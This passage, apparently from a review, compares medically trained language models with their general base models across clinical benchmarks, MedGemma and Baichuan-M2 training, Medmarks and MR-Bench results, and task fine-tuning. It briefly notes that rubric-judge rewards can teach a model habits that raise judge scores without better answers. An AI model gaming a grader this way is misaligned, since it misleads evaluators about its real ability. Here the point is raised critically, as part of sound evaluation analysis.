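Every test so far has given the model a list of answers to choose from. Jeong and colleagues accept that a medical model might show more of an advantage on open-ended tasks, which they did not test. *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* (Dada, Koraş and colleagues, 2024) compares 12 medical models with general counterparts on six clinical tasks, most of which require a written answer. Three tasks have short inputs: MedNLI, summarising a health question from a member of the public, and listing a patient's current problems from part of a progress note. The other three have long inputs: answering questions about the records of fictional patients (LongHealth), answering patients' questions about real discharge summaries, and assigning diagnosis codes to discharge summaries.

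Eleven of the 12 medical models scored lower than their general model on at least one task. Four scored lower on every task they were tested on, and one, a blend of BioMistral with its base model, scored higher on all six. The next table gives average changes in points relative to the general model, alongside the change on exam questions in earlier reports. Llama 2 models could not be run on the long tasks because their context window is too small.

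| Medical model | Exams, as reported earlier | Short clinical tasks | Long clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | +4.1 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| BioMistral-7B, blended | +4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| Internist.ai-7B | – | −2.1 | +5.5 |
| Meditron-7B | +6.1 | −7.1 | – |
| Meditron-70B | +3.6 | −4.6 | – |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | −0.6 | −15.2 | −13.5 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | +1.5 | −4.8 | −10.5 |
| Med42-v2-8B | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1.4 |
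| Med42-v2-70B | +2.8 | −7.6 | −15.1 |
| Aloe-8B | +2.2 | −5.9 | −8.7 |
| Meditron3-8B | – | −2.8 | −15.0 |
| Meditron3-70B | – | −2.2 | −8.5 |

Eight of the nine medical models with exam results scored higher on exams than the general models they were built from, but five of those eight did worse on the short clinical tasks. Exam scores were therefore a poor guide to how medical training would affect work with documents.

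The individual figures need some caution, though. Dada and colleagues used one prompt format per task, which can disadvantage either a medical or a general model, and they ran no significance tests. Several scores also depend on word overlap with a reference answer. Meditron-7B's average fell entirely because of MedNLI, where accuracy dropped from the base model's 29.5% to 2.4%. Both scores are worse than guessing, so even the base model was failing to handle the task's format. Meditron-7B improved slightly on the other two short tasks.

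The large losses among the Llama 3 models are harder to dismiss because they are much bigger than the others, occur in models from four developers, and come mostly from two failures. One part of LongHealth asks about information that is missing from the record, and the model should reply that the question can't be answered. Llama-3-70B-Instruct did so 91.7% of the time, OpenBioLLM-70B 62.9%, and Med42-v2-70B only about 13%. Among the 8-billion-weight versions, Llama 3 did so 56% of the time and OpenBioLLM under 2%. In the coding task, some medical models invented diagnosis codes by counting upwards from one code to the next, and others kept repeating the same words.

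A hospital would probably worry more about invented information than about a few points on an exam. Dorfner and colleagues also report this problem, but they don't independently confirm what Dada and colleagues found, because the two studies share several researchers and many of the same test results. The studies also show how much the result depends on choosing the right base model for comparison. Dorfner and colleagues report that BioMistral scored 8% on the missing-information questions, compared with 42% for Mistral version 0.2. But BioMistral was built from version 0.1, and Dada and colleagues report that it scored four points higher than that version.

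Repeating false beliefs about medicine is also a different error from inventing details about a patient. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, questioned models about 12 disputed or debunked claims, such as that magnet therapy works for arthritis. When asked directly whether there was evidence, medical models supported the claim in 17% of answers and general models in 10%. When the question was worded as if the claim were true, medical models supported it in 27% of answers and general models in 31%. These results don't show a clear difference, because the study covered only 12 claims and the general models were not the medical models' base models.

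### Was the biomedical text already in the base model?

The simplest explanation for the missing gains is that the extra training taught the models little new. Nearly all the medical models whose training data Jeong and colleagues could identify had trained on PubMed articles, and public datasets commonly used for general pretraining, such as the Pile, often contain PubMed too. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what Llama 3 was trained on, so this explanation can't be checked directly for the models that matter most.

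If the explanation is right, medical training should help less as base models improve, and the results roughly fit this. After task fine-tuning, both Meditron models, which are built from Llama 2, won on three of the four knowledge sets. The OpenBioLLM models are built from Llama 3, and the version with 70 billion weights won on two sets and the version with 8 billion on one. In the tests by Dada and colleagues, most improvements occurred in models built from Llama 2 or the first Mistral. Improvements in general models also brought larger gains than medical training did. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which had no medical training, outscored BioMistral on all six clinical tasks.

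Medical training should also help with material that is rare in general training text. Jia and colleagues tested this by asking models what 100 abbreviations from a Boston hospital's discharge notes stood for. They also estimated how many documents in large public training collections use each abbreviation in its clinical sense. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", occurs 10,766 times in the hospital's discharge notes, but they estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, a 4.5-terabyte public collection, use it in that sense. Of the models they tested on "AVSS", only the closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it right.

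Across all 100 abbreviations, frequency in the hospital's notes had almost no relation to frequency in Dolma (a rank correlation of 0.15). On a separate set, models did better on abbreviations that were more common in the training collections, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. General models therefore tend to do better on shorthand that is common online, which is often not what doctors write.

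The effect of medical training on this test varied with the base model and the training text:

| Medical model | Accuracy | Base model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MeLLaMA-13B (Llama 2) | 84% | 61% |
| Meditron-70B (Llama 2) | 81% | 73% |
| Clinical Camel-70B (Llama 2) | 80% | 73% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (Llama 3) | 80% | 83% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (Llama 3) | 64% | 64% |

On 100 questions, gaps of seven or eight points could be chance, but MeLLaMA's 23-point gain is too large for that. MeLLaMA is also the only model here trained on hospital notes. Those notes come from the same hospital as the test, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. Still, it suggests that the general model had much left to learn about notes and that PubMed was the wrong training data for this. The older ClinicalBERT results suggest the same.

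Training on medical text in languages other than English may also be worthwhile. Because such text is scarce, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pretraining Bridge the Performance Gap*, built a corpus of German medical text. They continued the pretraining of three general models on it and then merged models. This narrowed the performance gap between their models and much larger general ones.

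It is also unclear how much of the benefit of medical training comes from new facts. In *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on questions from single specialties. Training on a specialty did not necessarily give the best results in that specialty. Training on any one specialty also raised the probabilities that the models assigned to clinical terms from every specialty. If the main benefit were new facts, training on cardiology questions should mostly help with cardiology.

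### Forgetting and lost instruction-following

Redundant training text can explain why some medical models tied with their base models, but not why so many got worse. In those cases, medical training must have damaged something in the base model.

Dorfner and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, because models with continued pretraining, such as BioMistral and Meditron-7B, fell further behind general models than those only fine-tuned on example answers, such as OpenBioLLM. That argument depends heavily on which general models they used for comparison. Compared with its actual base model, BioMistral lost nothing on average, while OpenBioLLM and the larger Med42-v2, which had only post-training, had some of the largest declines. The kind of training doesn't seem to determine how much a model loses.

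The blended version of BioMistral provides better evidence of forgetting. Mixing the base model's weights back in improved on plain BioMistral in five of the six clinical tasks, as one would expect if medical training had pushed out something useful. Forgetting is also avoidable. After continued pretraining on a balanced mixture of text, the *BioMamba* biomedical models, which have a different internal design from Llama's, got better at predicting PubMed text and Wikipedia-style text and hardly changed on general web text. But much of the damage in Llama 3's medical versions looks like a loss of the ability to follow instructions, which is different from the ability to predict text.

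Meta had already given Llama 3's Instruct models extensive post-training, much of which medical fine-tuning could undo. Dada and colleagues saw medical models ignore instructions, especially when the input was long. They link this to an earlier paper, *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues, 2024), which showed that instruction-tuned models react strongly to how a request is worded. The failure on missing information could partly be the same problem. A model trained on thousands of exam questions, where one of the options is always right, may learn to always choose an answer.

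*Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on a task that needs little medical knowledge. The model reads a research article and judges whether it reports details that a good trial report should include. Most of the answers can be found by searching the text. BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM all did worse than general models, even though biomedical models of this kind have trained on very similar articles. A lack of medical knowledge is therefore very unlikely to explain their worse results.

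When medical training hurts performance, badly formed answers explain less of the loss on clinical notes than on exams. Limiting the models' output to a single letter removed more than half of the losses on knowledge questions, but only about a quarter of those on notes. Medical training also seems to have weakened the models' ability to read the notes or apply the instruction to them.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

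The newest base model in these head-to-head studies of text models is Llama 3.1, from 2024, and general models have improved a great deal since. If medical training adds less to better base models, the same training methods should help even less today. But some newer medical models are trained differently, so these results may not apply to them.

A few later comparisons include newer pairs. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tests critical appraisal with multiple-choice questions about the full text of research articles. Some general models outscored the medical versions made from them, and some medical versions scored higher, but the only significant gap under McNemar's test was between Qwen3-8B and II-Medical-8B.

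Results on medical images are similar. Jeong and colleagues also tested two older medical models that accept images, and these tied with their base models in at least three quarters of comparisons. In the much broader *MMBU* (2026), only about half of the medically adapted models beat their base models. MedGemma-4B, a recent Google model, had the strongest result, winning 18.7% of its comparisons and losing 13.4%.

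## Does newer medical post-training succeed where pretraining did not?

Developers of newer medical models, notably Google's MedGemma and the models from the Chinese company Baichuan, rely less on journal articles and more on post-training with medical questions. Most of the newer models beat comparable general models on exam-style questions, but the gains have not carried over reliably to real patient records. Medical training may not explain all of the gains, because the medical models often reason at greater length.

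### How Google trained MedGemma

*MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes two main models, with 4 billion and 27 billion weights, which Google built from its general open-weight Gemma 3 models. The smaller one accepts images, so Google also pretrained it further on X-rays, skin photographs and other medical images. The larger one handles only text, and Google trained it on medicine only in post-training. Google added no medical text to either model's pretraining because Gemma 3's original training text was already large and general.

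Post-training begins with distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. Google took the training questions of seven medical sets, including 182,806 from MedMCQA and 9,275 from MedQA. The larger model, or teacher, wrote about 200,000 more after seeing five real questions at a time. It also answered the questions, and MedGemma learned both from its answers and from the probabilities it had given to possible next tokens. At each position in an answer, this kind of training tries to reduce

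> loss = −Σ q(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over the possible tokens v, q(v) is the teacher's probability for a token and p(v) is the student's. Suppose an answer starts with "She should", and the teacher gives "stop" a probability of 0.7, "discontinue" 0.2 and "continue" 0.01. Ordinary instruction tuning on the answer "She should stop" would treat the other two words as equally wrong. Distillation also teaches the student that "discontinue" is a good alternative and "continue" is not.

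The next stage is reinforcement learning, and Google lists the same seven question sets among the training data for it. Google added the medical material to the recipe it had used for Gemma 3's own post-training, so MedGemma learned to answer medical questions alongside other kinds of request. The developers of several Llama 3 medical models instead fine-tuned a finished chat model and seem to have damaged its ability to follow instructions. MedGemma still lost some general ability. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 27-billion-weight model scored 60.2%, compared with 67.5% for Gemma 3. Google calls such losses minor, but a difference of seven points on 12,032 questions is far more than chance would produce. However, Gemma 3's score comes from an earlier report, so the test conditions may have differed.

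### How Baichuan trained M2

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Baichuan-M2*, describe a longer training process for a model with 32 billion weights. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a general Alibaba model with no instruction tuning. They had also tried Qwen3-32B, but found that training it was less stable and that its existing post-training led to worse performance.

The first stage was a light round of domain-adaptive pretraining, so M2 does not test post-training alone. The medical text, quite different from Meditron's, came from textbooks, drug references, recent guidelines and de-identified patient records. The developers rewrote it for clarity and added notes explaining the reasoning behind important conclusions. Only two fifths of the mixture was medical. The rest was general text and mathematics, on which training penalised M2 for drifting from the original model's predictions.

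The developers then instruction-tuned the model on 2 million examples, about 20% of them medical. DeepSeek-R1 generated most of the step-by-step reasoning. For questions with known answers, an automatic check removed faulty responses. Public medical datasets consist mostly of exam questions, so the developers added examples of triage, record writing and conversations between a simulated doctor and patient.

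For reinforcement learning, they used a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

> advantage of answer i = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the advantages are 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. Training makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the last two less likely. A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too much at once.

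The rewards changed over three stages. In the first, the model answered mathematics, programming and medical questions that each had one correct answer, which a program could check. This stage improved its reasoning about complex cases more than its recall of medical facts, as the developers had expected.

The second stage used open-ended questions. A separate model wrote a rubric for each question, and a model judge scored M2's answers against it. The rubric writer learned from examples that clinical experts had selected and weighted. To discourage needlessly long answers, the developers added a bonus of 4/√n for an answer of n tokens, so a 400-token answer would get 0.2 and a 1,600-token answer 0.1. The bonus applied only when the answers in the group were already good, because otherwise the model might have learned to sacrifice quality for brevity.

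In the last stage, M2 questioned simulated patients. Each had a personality, a social background and a medical history taken from a real de-identified record. For example, a patient short of money might resist expensive treatment. One component checked the patient's replies against the record to keep the patient from contradicting it or revealing details too early. The rubric writer then produced criteria for a particular point in the conversation, and M2's next reply earned a reward based on them.

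This training is very different from further pretraining on PubMed articles, where the model predicts one token at a time and a routine phrase about methods counts as much as the finding a doctor would need. Reinforcement learning scores a whole answer, and the simulated patients let the model practice asking for missing information, which it cannot do by training on articles. But the quality of the rewards depends on the quality of the questions and judges used to produce them.

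Baichuan-M3 is much larger, with 235 billion parameters. According to *Medmarks*, Baichuan fine-tuned it from Qwen3-235B-A22B Thinking, a general reasoning model. Unlike M2, it therefore started from a model that already had extensive post-training.

### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Google's results for the 27-billion-weight MedGemma include both tests that it had practised for and tests that were new to it.

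| Test | Did MedGemma train on questions from this set? | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Yes | 74.9 | 87.7 |
| MedMCQA | Yes | 62.6 | 74.2 |
| PubMedQA | Yes | 73.4 | 76.8 |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | No | 15.7 | 25.7 |
| AgentClinic, hospital cases | No | 35.2 | 46.0 |
| EHRQA, synthetic records | No | 84.2 | 86.3 |

The gains on the first three tests partly reflect fine-tuning on those tasks. Google states that it used only the training questions, but it lists 1,000 PubMedQA examples without explaining the number. The whole labelled set contains 1,000 questions, including the 500 test questions.

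MedXpertQA, a set of very hard specialist questions, provides better evidence. MedGemma gained 10 points on 2,450 questions that it had not trained on, which is too much to be chance. In AgentClinic, the model has to interview a simulated patient, order tests and make a diagnosis. MedGemma gained 10.8 points on the version in the table, which has only 200 cases, drawn from real hospital records. Google reports no significance test. A rough 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 20 points, so there is probably some improvement, but its size is very uncertain.

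Google also tested the two models under different conditions. It used test-time scaling (extra computation while answering) for MedGemma's results on the first three tests, but does not list it for Gemma 3. On the medical tests, it ran MedGemma at a temperature of 0, so it always chose the most probable token, but left Gemma 3 at its default setting.

### Medmarks compares 61 models

*Medmarks*, released in May 2026, tests 61 models on 30 benchmarks, with some models run under several settings for a total of 71 entries. A program can check the answers on 19 of the benchmarks, which include the usual exam sets, medical calculations and questions about long patient cases. The other 11 are open-ended tasks, such as writing a treatment plan, and language models grade most of them. Only 12 models were tested on the open-ended tasks.

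*Medmarks* ranks the models by win rate, the share of other models that each one outscores, with a tie counting as half. The overall rate is a weighted average, in which N_d is the number of questions in benchmark d:

> overall win rate = Σ log(N_d) × (win rate on d) / Σ log(N_d)

The logarithm keeps the largest benchmarks from dominating. A Spanish exam set with 12,800 questions counts only about twice as much as M-ARC, a set of 100 questions designed to catch inflexible reasoning.

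These rates are hard to translate into accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the leader on the checkable benchmarks, has a rate of only 0.663, and Gemma 3 4B, near the bottom, still has 0.321. Either the ranking varies greatly between benchmarks, or the published rates come from a somewhat different calculation.

The next table gives the win rates on the checkable benchmarks for each medical model and the general model that *Medmarks* compares it with. It also shows how many hours each model needed on Nvidia H100 chips to complete those benchmarks.

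| Medical model | General model | Win rate: general → medical | H100 hours: general → medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 → 0.378 | 3 → 25 |
| MedGemma 4B 1.5 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 → 0.376 | 3 → 17 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 → 0.502 | 6 → 40 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 → 0.552 | 17 → 69 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.500 → 0.552 | 6 → 47 |
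| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 → 0.598 | 403 → 241 |

Five of the six medical models scored higher than the general model. By the formula above, MedGemma 27B's gain of 0.041 means it outscored about three more of the other 70 entries on an average benchmark. *Medmarks* reports no significance tests for these gains, so some could be due to chance.

The paper gives inconsistent win rates for AntAngelMed. The text and the full ranking give the win rates in the table, but a smaller table in the paper gives 0.487 for Ling Flash 2.0 and 0.489 for AntAngelMed, which would make them practically equal. Several other models' rates also differ slightly between the full ranking and the smaller table, so the smaller table may come from an earlier calculation.

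### The order of the answers

*Medmarks* ran most of its multiple-choice benchmarks three times, once with the options in their original order and twice with them shuffled. On M-ARC, the best and worst scores of Grok 4, a closed model, were 11 points apart. The gap was only 2 points when the test was repeated without changing the order, so most of the variation came from the order of the options. For GPT-5.1, the gap was 5 points with shuffling and 3 without, a difference of only two answers on the 100 questions.

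Small models were generally more sensitive to the order. They also lost more accuracy when another set of questions gained a fifth option. This sensitivity adds noise to comparisons such as MedGemma 4B against Gemma 3 4B. Running a benchmark three times reduces the noise, but three of the larger benchmarks had only one run.

### Medical knowledge or longer reasoning?

In the five pairs where the medical model did better, it also used four to nine times as much computing time. Computing time is only a rough guide to how much each model wrote, because the researchers could not tune the software for all 61 models, but differences this large suggest that the medical models reasoned at much greater length. *Medmarks* acknowledges this problem in comparing Baichuan-M2, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, which is not one.

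More reasoning can produce gains of this size without any medical training. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss 20b from low to high increased its win rate from 0.482 to 0.536, a larger gain than MedGemma 27B made over Gemma 3 27B. Reasoning doesn't always help, since the smallest reasoning version of the general model Ministral 3 scored lower than the ordinary version. But part of MedGemma's advantage could well come from learning to reason longer before it answers.

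That would still benefit someone using MedGemma, but a general reasoning model might help as much or more. Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking, which is close in size to MedGemma 27B and Baichuan-M2, had a win rate of 0.559, slightly above M2's 0.552 and well above MedGemma's 0.502.

Baichuan-M3 provides the fairest comparison, because it and its base model are both reasoning models. M3 scored very slightly below its base model on the checkable benchmarks but needed 40% less computing time, which *Medmarks* attributes to shorter reasoning. At the paper's price of $2 per chip-hour, M3 cost about $0.0039 per question and its base model $0.0066. Medical post-training may therefore have made the model cheaper to run without making it more accurate.

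Token use also affects the comparison with closed models. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used fewer than 500 tokens per answer on average, while GLM 4.7, the highest-ranked open-weight model, used about 2,700. By the paper's estimate, GLM 4.7 cost more per question than the cheapest leading closed models. But two closed models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, cost roughly ten times as much per question as the others.

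### Open-ended answers

On the open-ended benchmarks, M3 had a higher win rate than its base model (0.568 compared with 0.516). This is the best sign in *Medmarks* that medical post-training can improve a strong reasoning model. But the lead is small. With only 11 other models in the comparison, M3 outscored about half a model more than its base did on an average benchmark. Baichuan-M2 also had a higher win rate than Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking on these tasks (0.476 compared with 0.413), but that model is not its base.

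Part of this advantage may come from how the benchmarks are scored. M2's training rewarded answers that satisfied a model judge's rubric, and HealthBench, one of the open-ended benchmarks, scores answers in almost the same way. Such training can teach a model to be thorough and ask useful questions, but it can also teach habits that mainly raise its scores from judges.

Different judges can give the same answers very different scores. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, had two judges score a small Qwen model's answers to 500 HealthBench conversations. The average score was 0.247 from GPT-4.1 and 0.420 from GPT-4.1-mini. In one conversation, a user asked about taking massive doses of vitamins for hair loss, and one criterion was whether the answer clarified which vitamins the user meant. GPT-4.1-mini awarded the points because the answer named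 several vitamins, but GPT-4.1 withheld them because the Qwen model had not asked the user. *Medmarks* scored HealthBench with a single judge.

M3 also appears to have lost its base model's ability to use a calculator tool. When the researchers gave models a calculator for medical calculations, M3 got 77 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without one. On 96% of those questions, it made no attempt to use a tool.

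### MR-Bench tests decisions from real records

*Medmarks* uses only openly available data, so it leaves out benchmarks built on MIMIC, the restricted hospital database behind most of the note-based question sets. Ren and colleagues built MR-Bench from MIMIC. They chose 1,000 hospital admissions, 250 from each of four periods, so that the questions would cover changes in medical practice.

GPT-4o extracted each patient's history, allergies and admission medicines from the notes. The researchers did not give models the whole discharge summary because it could reveal the later diagnosis and treatment. In one task, the model is given part of the patient's prescription list and has to identify the missing drugs. Many of the wrong options are drugs known to interact dangerously with a correct one. In the other task, the model has to choose the procedures the patient underwent. Both tasks offer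 eight options, and more than one can be correct.

The tasks are difficult, and even GPT-5 averaged only 64.1%. Some answers marked wrong may be reasonable, since the answer key records what the hospital did, and another doctor might have chosen differently.

Ren and colleagues compared 13 medical models with their base models, all with fewer than 10 billion weights. They also tested the models on eight existing question sets, mostly exam-style. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for five of the pairs.

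| Medical model | Base model | Existing question sets: base → medical | MR-Bench: base → medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | Gemma 3 4B | 44.0 → 51.6 | 37.1 → 26.9 |
| m1-7B-23K | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6 → 59.8 | 40.4 → 39.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6 → 58.4 | 40.4 → 41.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.5 → 57.8 | 28.5 → 37.3 |
| MedS³-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.5 → 58.5 | 28.5 → 43.3 |

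MedGemma-4B and m1-7B-23K, which learned partly from reasoning written by a stronger model, both improved on the existing question sets but did worse on MR-Bench. Only MedGemma's drop in accuracy on procedures, from 50.4% to 32.4%, is large enough to be convincing. The paper reports no significance tests for MR-Bench, but m1 lost 0.7 points on medicines and 2.0 on procedures, which could easily be chance on about 1,000 questions each. MedGemma's small loss on medicines could be chance too.

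The cause of that drop is unclear. The exam questions in MedGemma's training have one right answer, so the model may have learned to stop after choosing one, while the correct answer in MR-Bench is often a set of procedures. Its extra training on medical images could also have weakened its ability to read text. So the drop may not mean that MedGemma knows less about procedures, but such errors would matter just as much to someone using the model.

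A third model, ClinicalGPT-R1, also scored below its base model, but its released weights appear to be faulty. When the researchers asked it how to stop a cough, it repeated its answer several times, then generated a cell biology exam question and a mathematics problem.

### Do the two studies conflict?

MedGemma-4B did better than its base model in *Medmarks* but worse on MR-Bench. These results can both be right, because the first comes mainly from exam questions and the second from hospital records. Results from the 4B model also poorly predict those of the larger one. In Google's AgentClinic tests, the small versions of both MedGemma and Gemma 3 had trouble following the instructions, while MedGemma-27B improved on cases drawn from the same hospital database as MR-Bench. Ren and colleagues did not test MedGemma-27B.

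MR-Bench is more favourable to medical training than these two models suggest. Ten of the 13 medical models beat their base models on it, often by around ten points. But nine of those ten were built on Llama models that scored below 30%, and the tenth, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, gained just 0.6 points over its stronger base model, Qwen2.5. The 8-billion-parameter version, trained similarly, gained 8.8 points over Llama 3.1.

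The prompts may have increased these gains. Ren and colleagues tested medical models with the prompts in their developers' test code when it had been published, but gave the general models a standard prompt. Jeong and colleagues had searched for each model's best prompt, but neither Ren and colleagues nor *Medmarks* did. Even with a possible advantage from the prompts, the best of the 13 medical models on MR-Bench, MedS³-8B, scored 43.3%, slightly below the 43.6% of Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size.

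## When does fine-tuning on the task itself pay?

If one kind of question comes up thousands of times at a hospital, and staff recorded the answers in past cases, the hospital can fine-tune either a general or a medical model on those cases. The gains are often much larger than those from medical training, but they hold over a narrower range of questions.

### What labelled examples teach

Unlike medical training, task fine-tuning prepares a model for one known kind of question, and much of the improvement may come without any new medical knowledge. The model learns the format of the answers, the local rules for choosing between them, and how common each answer is.

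Emergency triage shows the effect of learning how common each answer is. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) trained eight small general models on data from about 1,250 patients at a Boston hospital. The models had to assign each patient an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In the full set of 2,083 patients, 91% were at level 2 or 3 and none were at level 5. With a zero-shot prompt, Llama-3.2-1B got 29% of the levels right, which is worse than always answering 2. After fine-tuning, it got 65% right, slightly more than a fine-tuned Llama eight times its size.

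Learning to favour levels 2 and 3 could account for much of that gain, but it helps only where the mix of patients is similar to the study's. All the patients in this study had hospital discharge notes, so the data included almost none of the mild cases that an emergency department normally sends home.

Closed models can also be fine-tuned if their makers offer this as a service. Kim (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o this way in *MedBioLM*, training it separately for each kind of question.

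| Test | Measure | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, choosing an option | Accuracy | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| MedQA, writing a short answer | ROUGE-1 | 4.4 | 43.2 |
| PubMedQA | Accuracy | 44.7 | 78.9 |

On MedQA, fine-tuning barely changed how often GPT-4o chose the right option but made its written answers much more similar to the reference answers, so it had mostly learned how to phrase them. On PubMedQA, fine-tuning reduced the share of questions GPT-4o answered with "maybe" from 59% to 19%. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 77.6% without fine-tuning, so GPT-4o's low score probably came more from answering "maybe" too often than from trouble understanding the abstracts.

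### Echocardiogram reports

*EchoQA* (Moukheiber, Moukheiber and colleagues, 2025) presents 771,244 question-answer pairs built from reports on echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart. Clinical experts sorted sentences from the reports by abnormality and severity, and the researchers matched these sentences to each patient's report to produce the answers. If a report described the same abnormality as both mild and moderate, they kept the more severe finding, a rule that a model can learn from examples but may not guess from a question.

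The study used data from 10,000 patients, 70% for training and 20% for testing. It fine-tuned nine open-weight models with LoRA and prompted four closed models with either zero or three examples. The table shows token F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

| Model | Type | No examples | Three examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Open, general | 0.318 | – | 0.979 |
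| Zephyr-7B | Open, general | 0.263 | – | 0.979 |
| Llama-8B | Open, general | 0.297 | – | 0.954 |
| Phi-3-mini | Open, general | 0.247 | – | 0.910 |
| Falcon-7B | Open, general | 0.059 | – | 0.279 |
| BioMistral-7B | Open, medical | 0.254 | – | 0.967 |
| Med42 | Open, medical | 0.607 | – | 0.712 |
| Meditron-7B | Open, medical | 0.086 | – | 0.117 |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | Open, medical | 0.090 | – | 0.101 |
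| GPT-4o | Closed, general | 0.586 | 0.843 | – |
| Amazon Titan | Closed, general | 0.641 | 0.687 | – |
| Cohere | Closed, general | 0.397 | 0.655 | – |
| Claude | Closed, general | 0.343 | 0.303 | – |

After fine-tuning, the general Llama-8B did far better than Med42 and Meditron-7B. But BioMistral nearly matched Mistral, and the general model Falcon did badly, so medical training doesn't explain the pattern. Problems with the fine-tuning seem a more likely cause. The researchers used one learning rate for every model, and Med42's scores varied much more between runs than the successful models' scores did. Jeong and colleagues, who tried 15 settings for each model, had no trouble fine-tuning Meditron-7B.

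### Why word overlap favours the tuned model

The reference answers in *EchoQA* come from sentences in the reports. A model fine-tuned on thousands of these answers learns to repeat the right sentence. A prompted chat model that uses its own words loses marks even when its answer is correct.

Suppose the reference is "Left ventricular wall thickness is normal." A chat model answers, "No. The report describes normal left ventricular wall thickness, so there is no sign of hypertrophy." All six words of the reference appear in the answer, so recall is 1. But the answer has 15 words, not counting "the", so precision is 6/15 and token F1 is only 0.57, even though nothing in the answer is wrong.

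Something like this probably happened to the closed models. Three examples raised GPT-4o's score by 0.26, even though they contained no information about the patient. Clinicians reviewed 1,500 answers from the fine-tuned Mistral and judged 1,485 correct, so its high score reflects accurate answers. They did not review GPT-4o's answers, so the 0.14 gap between the two models can't be interpreted as a difference in accuracy.

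People who read the answers sometimes prefer the untuned model. One physician who compared long answers from GPT-4o and Kim's fine-tuned version generally found GPT-4o's more accurate. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar conflict in summaries of research articles. A fine-tuned BART model (an older, smaller model) scored 0.43 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.24 for GPT-4. Two doctors rated 50 summaries from each model from 1 to 5. GPT-4 scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 vs. 4.76) and clearly higher for readability (4.73 vs. 4.05), but lower for completeness (3.57 vs. 4.02).

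### Predicting what happens to a patient

Fine-tuning can also produce large gains when a model judge grades answers on their meaning. *Future Querying* (Willems, Butterworth and colleagues, 2026) gave models a patient's record up to some date and asked about later events, such as whether a complication would develop, using the rest of the record for the answers. The researchers made 164,911 such questions from the notes of 9,733 intensive-care patients and another 53,612 from invented patient histories.

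One study used LoRA to fine-tune two general models, Gemma3-4B and Gemma3-12B, and the medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B. MedGemma was the weakest before fine-tuning but improved the most on the hospital records, gaining 21.5 percentage points in accuracy and drawing level with Gemma3-12B. After fine-tuning, all three models scored 43–46% on the hospital records and 46–51% on the invented histories.

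MedGemma's medical training therefore gave it no advantage at the start, but did no lasting harm. Jeong and colleagues likewise found that medical and general models mostly tied on clinical notes after both were fine-tuned. The training examples seem to matter more than the choice between models of this kind.

Some of the gain may still come from style. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions and reference answers and judged the results, so tuned models could learn the level of detail it marks as correct. It also marked refusals wrong, and fine-tuning on examples that all contain an answer would discourage refusals. The tuned models remained below the best prompted ones, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, which scored just over 50% on the hospital records.

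### Narrow tasks and broad ones

Chen and colleagues compared prompted and fine-tuned models on 12 sets of biomedical tasks. Older, smaller models fine-tuned on each task beat prompted large models on 10 of the 12, all except the two question-answering sets. The table shows six of the sets, with GPT-4's best score from prompts with no, one or five fixed examples.

| Task | Older fine-tuned model | GPT-4, prompted | Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned |
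|---|---|---|---|
| Find disease names (NCBI Disease) | 90.9 | 63.9 | 86.8 |
| Classify links between chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) | 73.4 | 37.6 | 46.1 |
| Label cancer articles by topic (HoC) | 88.8 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| Summarise articles (PubMed) | 43.2 | 24.4 | 18.6 |
| Answer exam questions (MedQA, five options) | 42.0 | 76.5 | 44.6 |
| Answer research questions (PubMedQA) | 73.4 | 75.8 | 80.4 |

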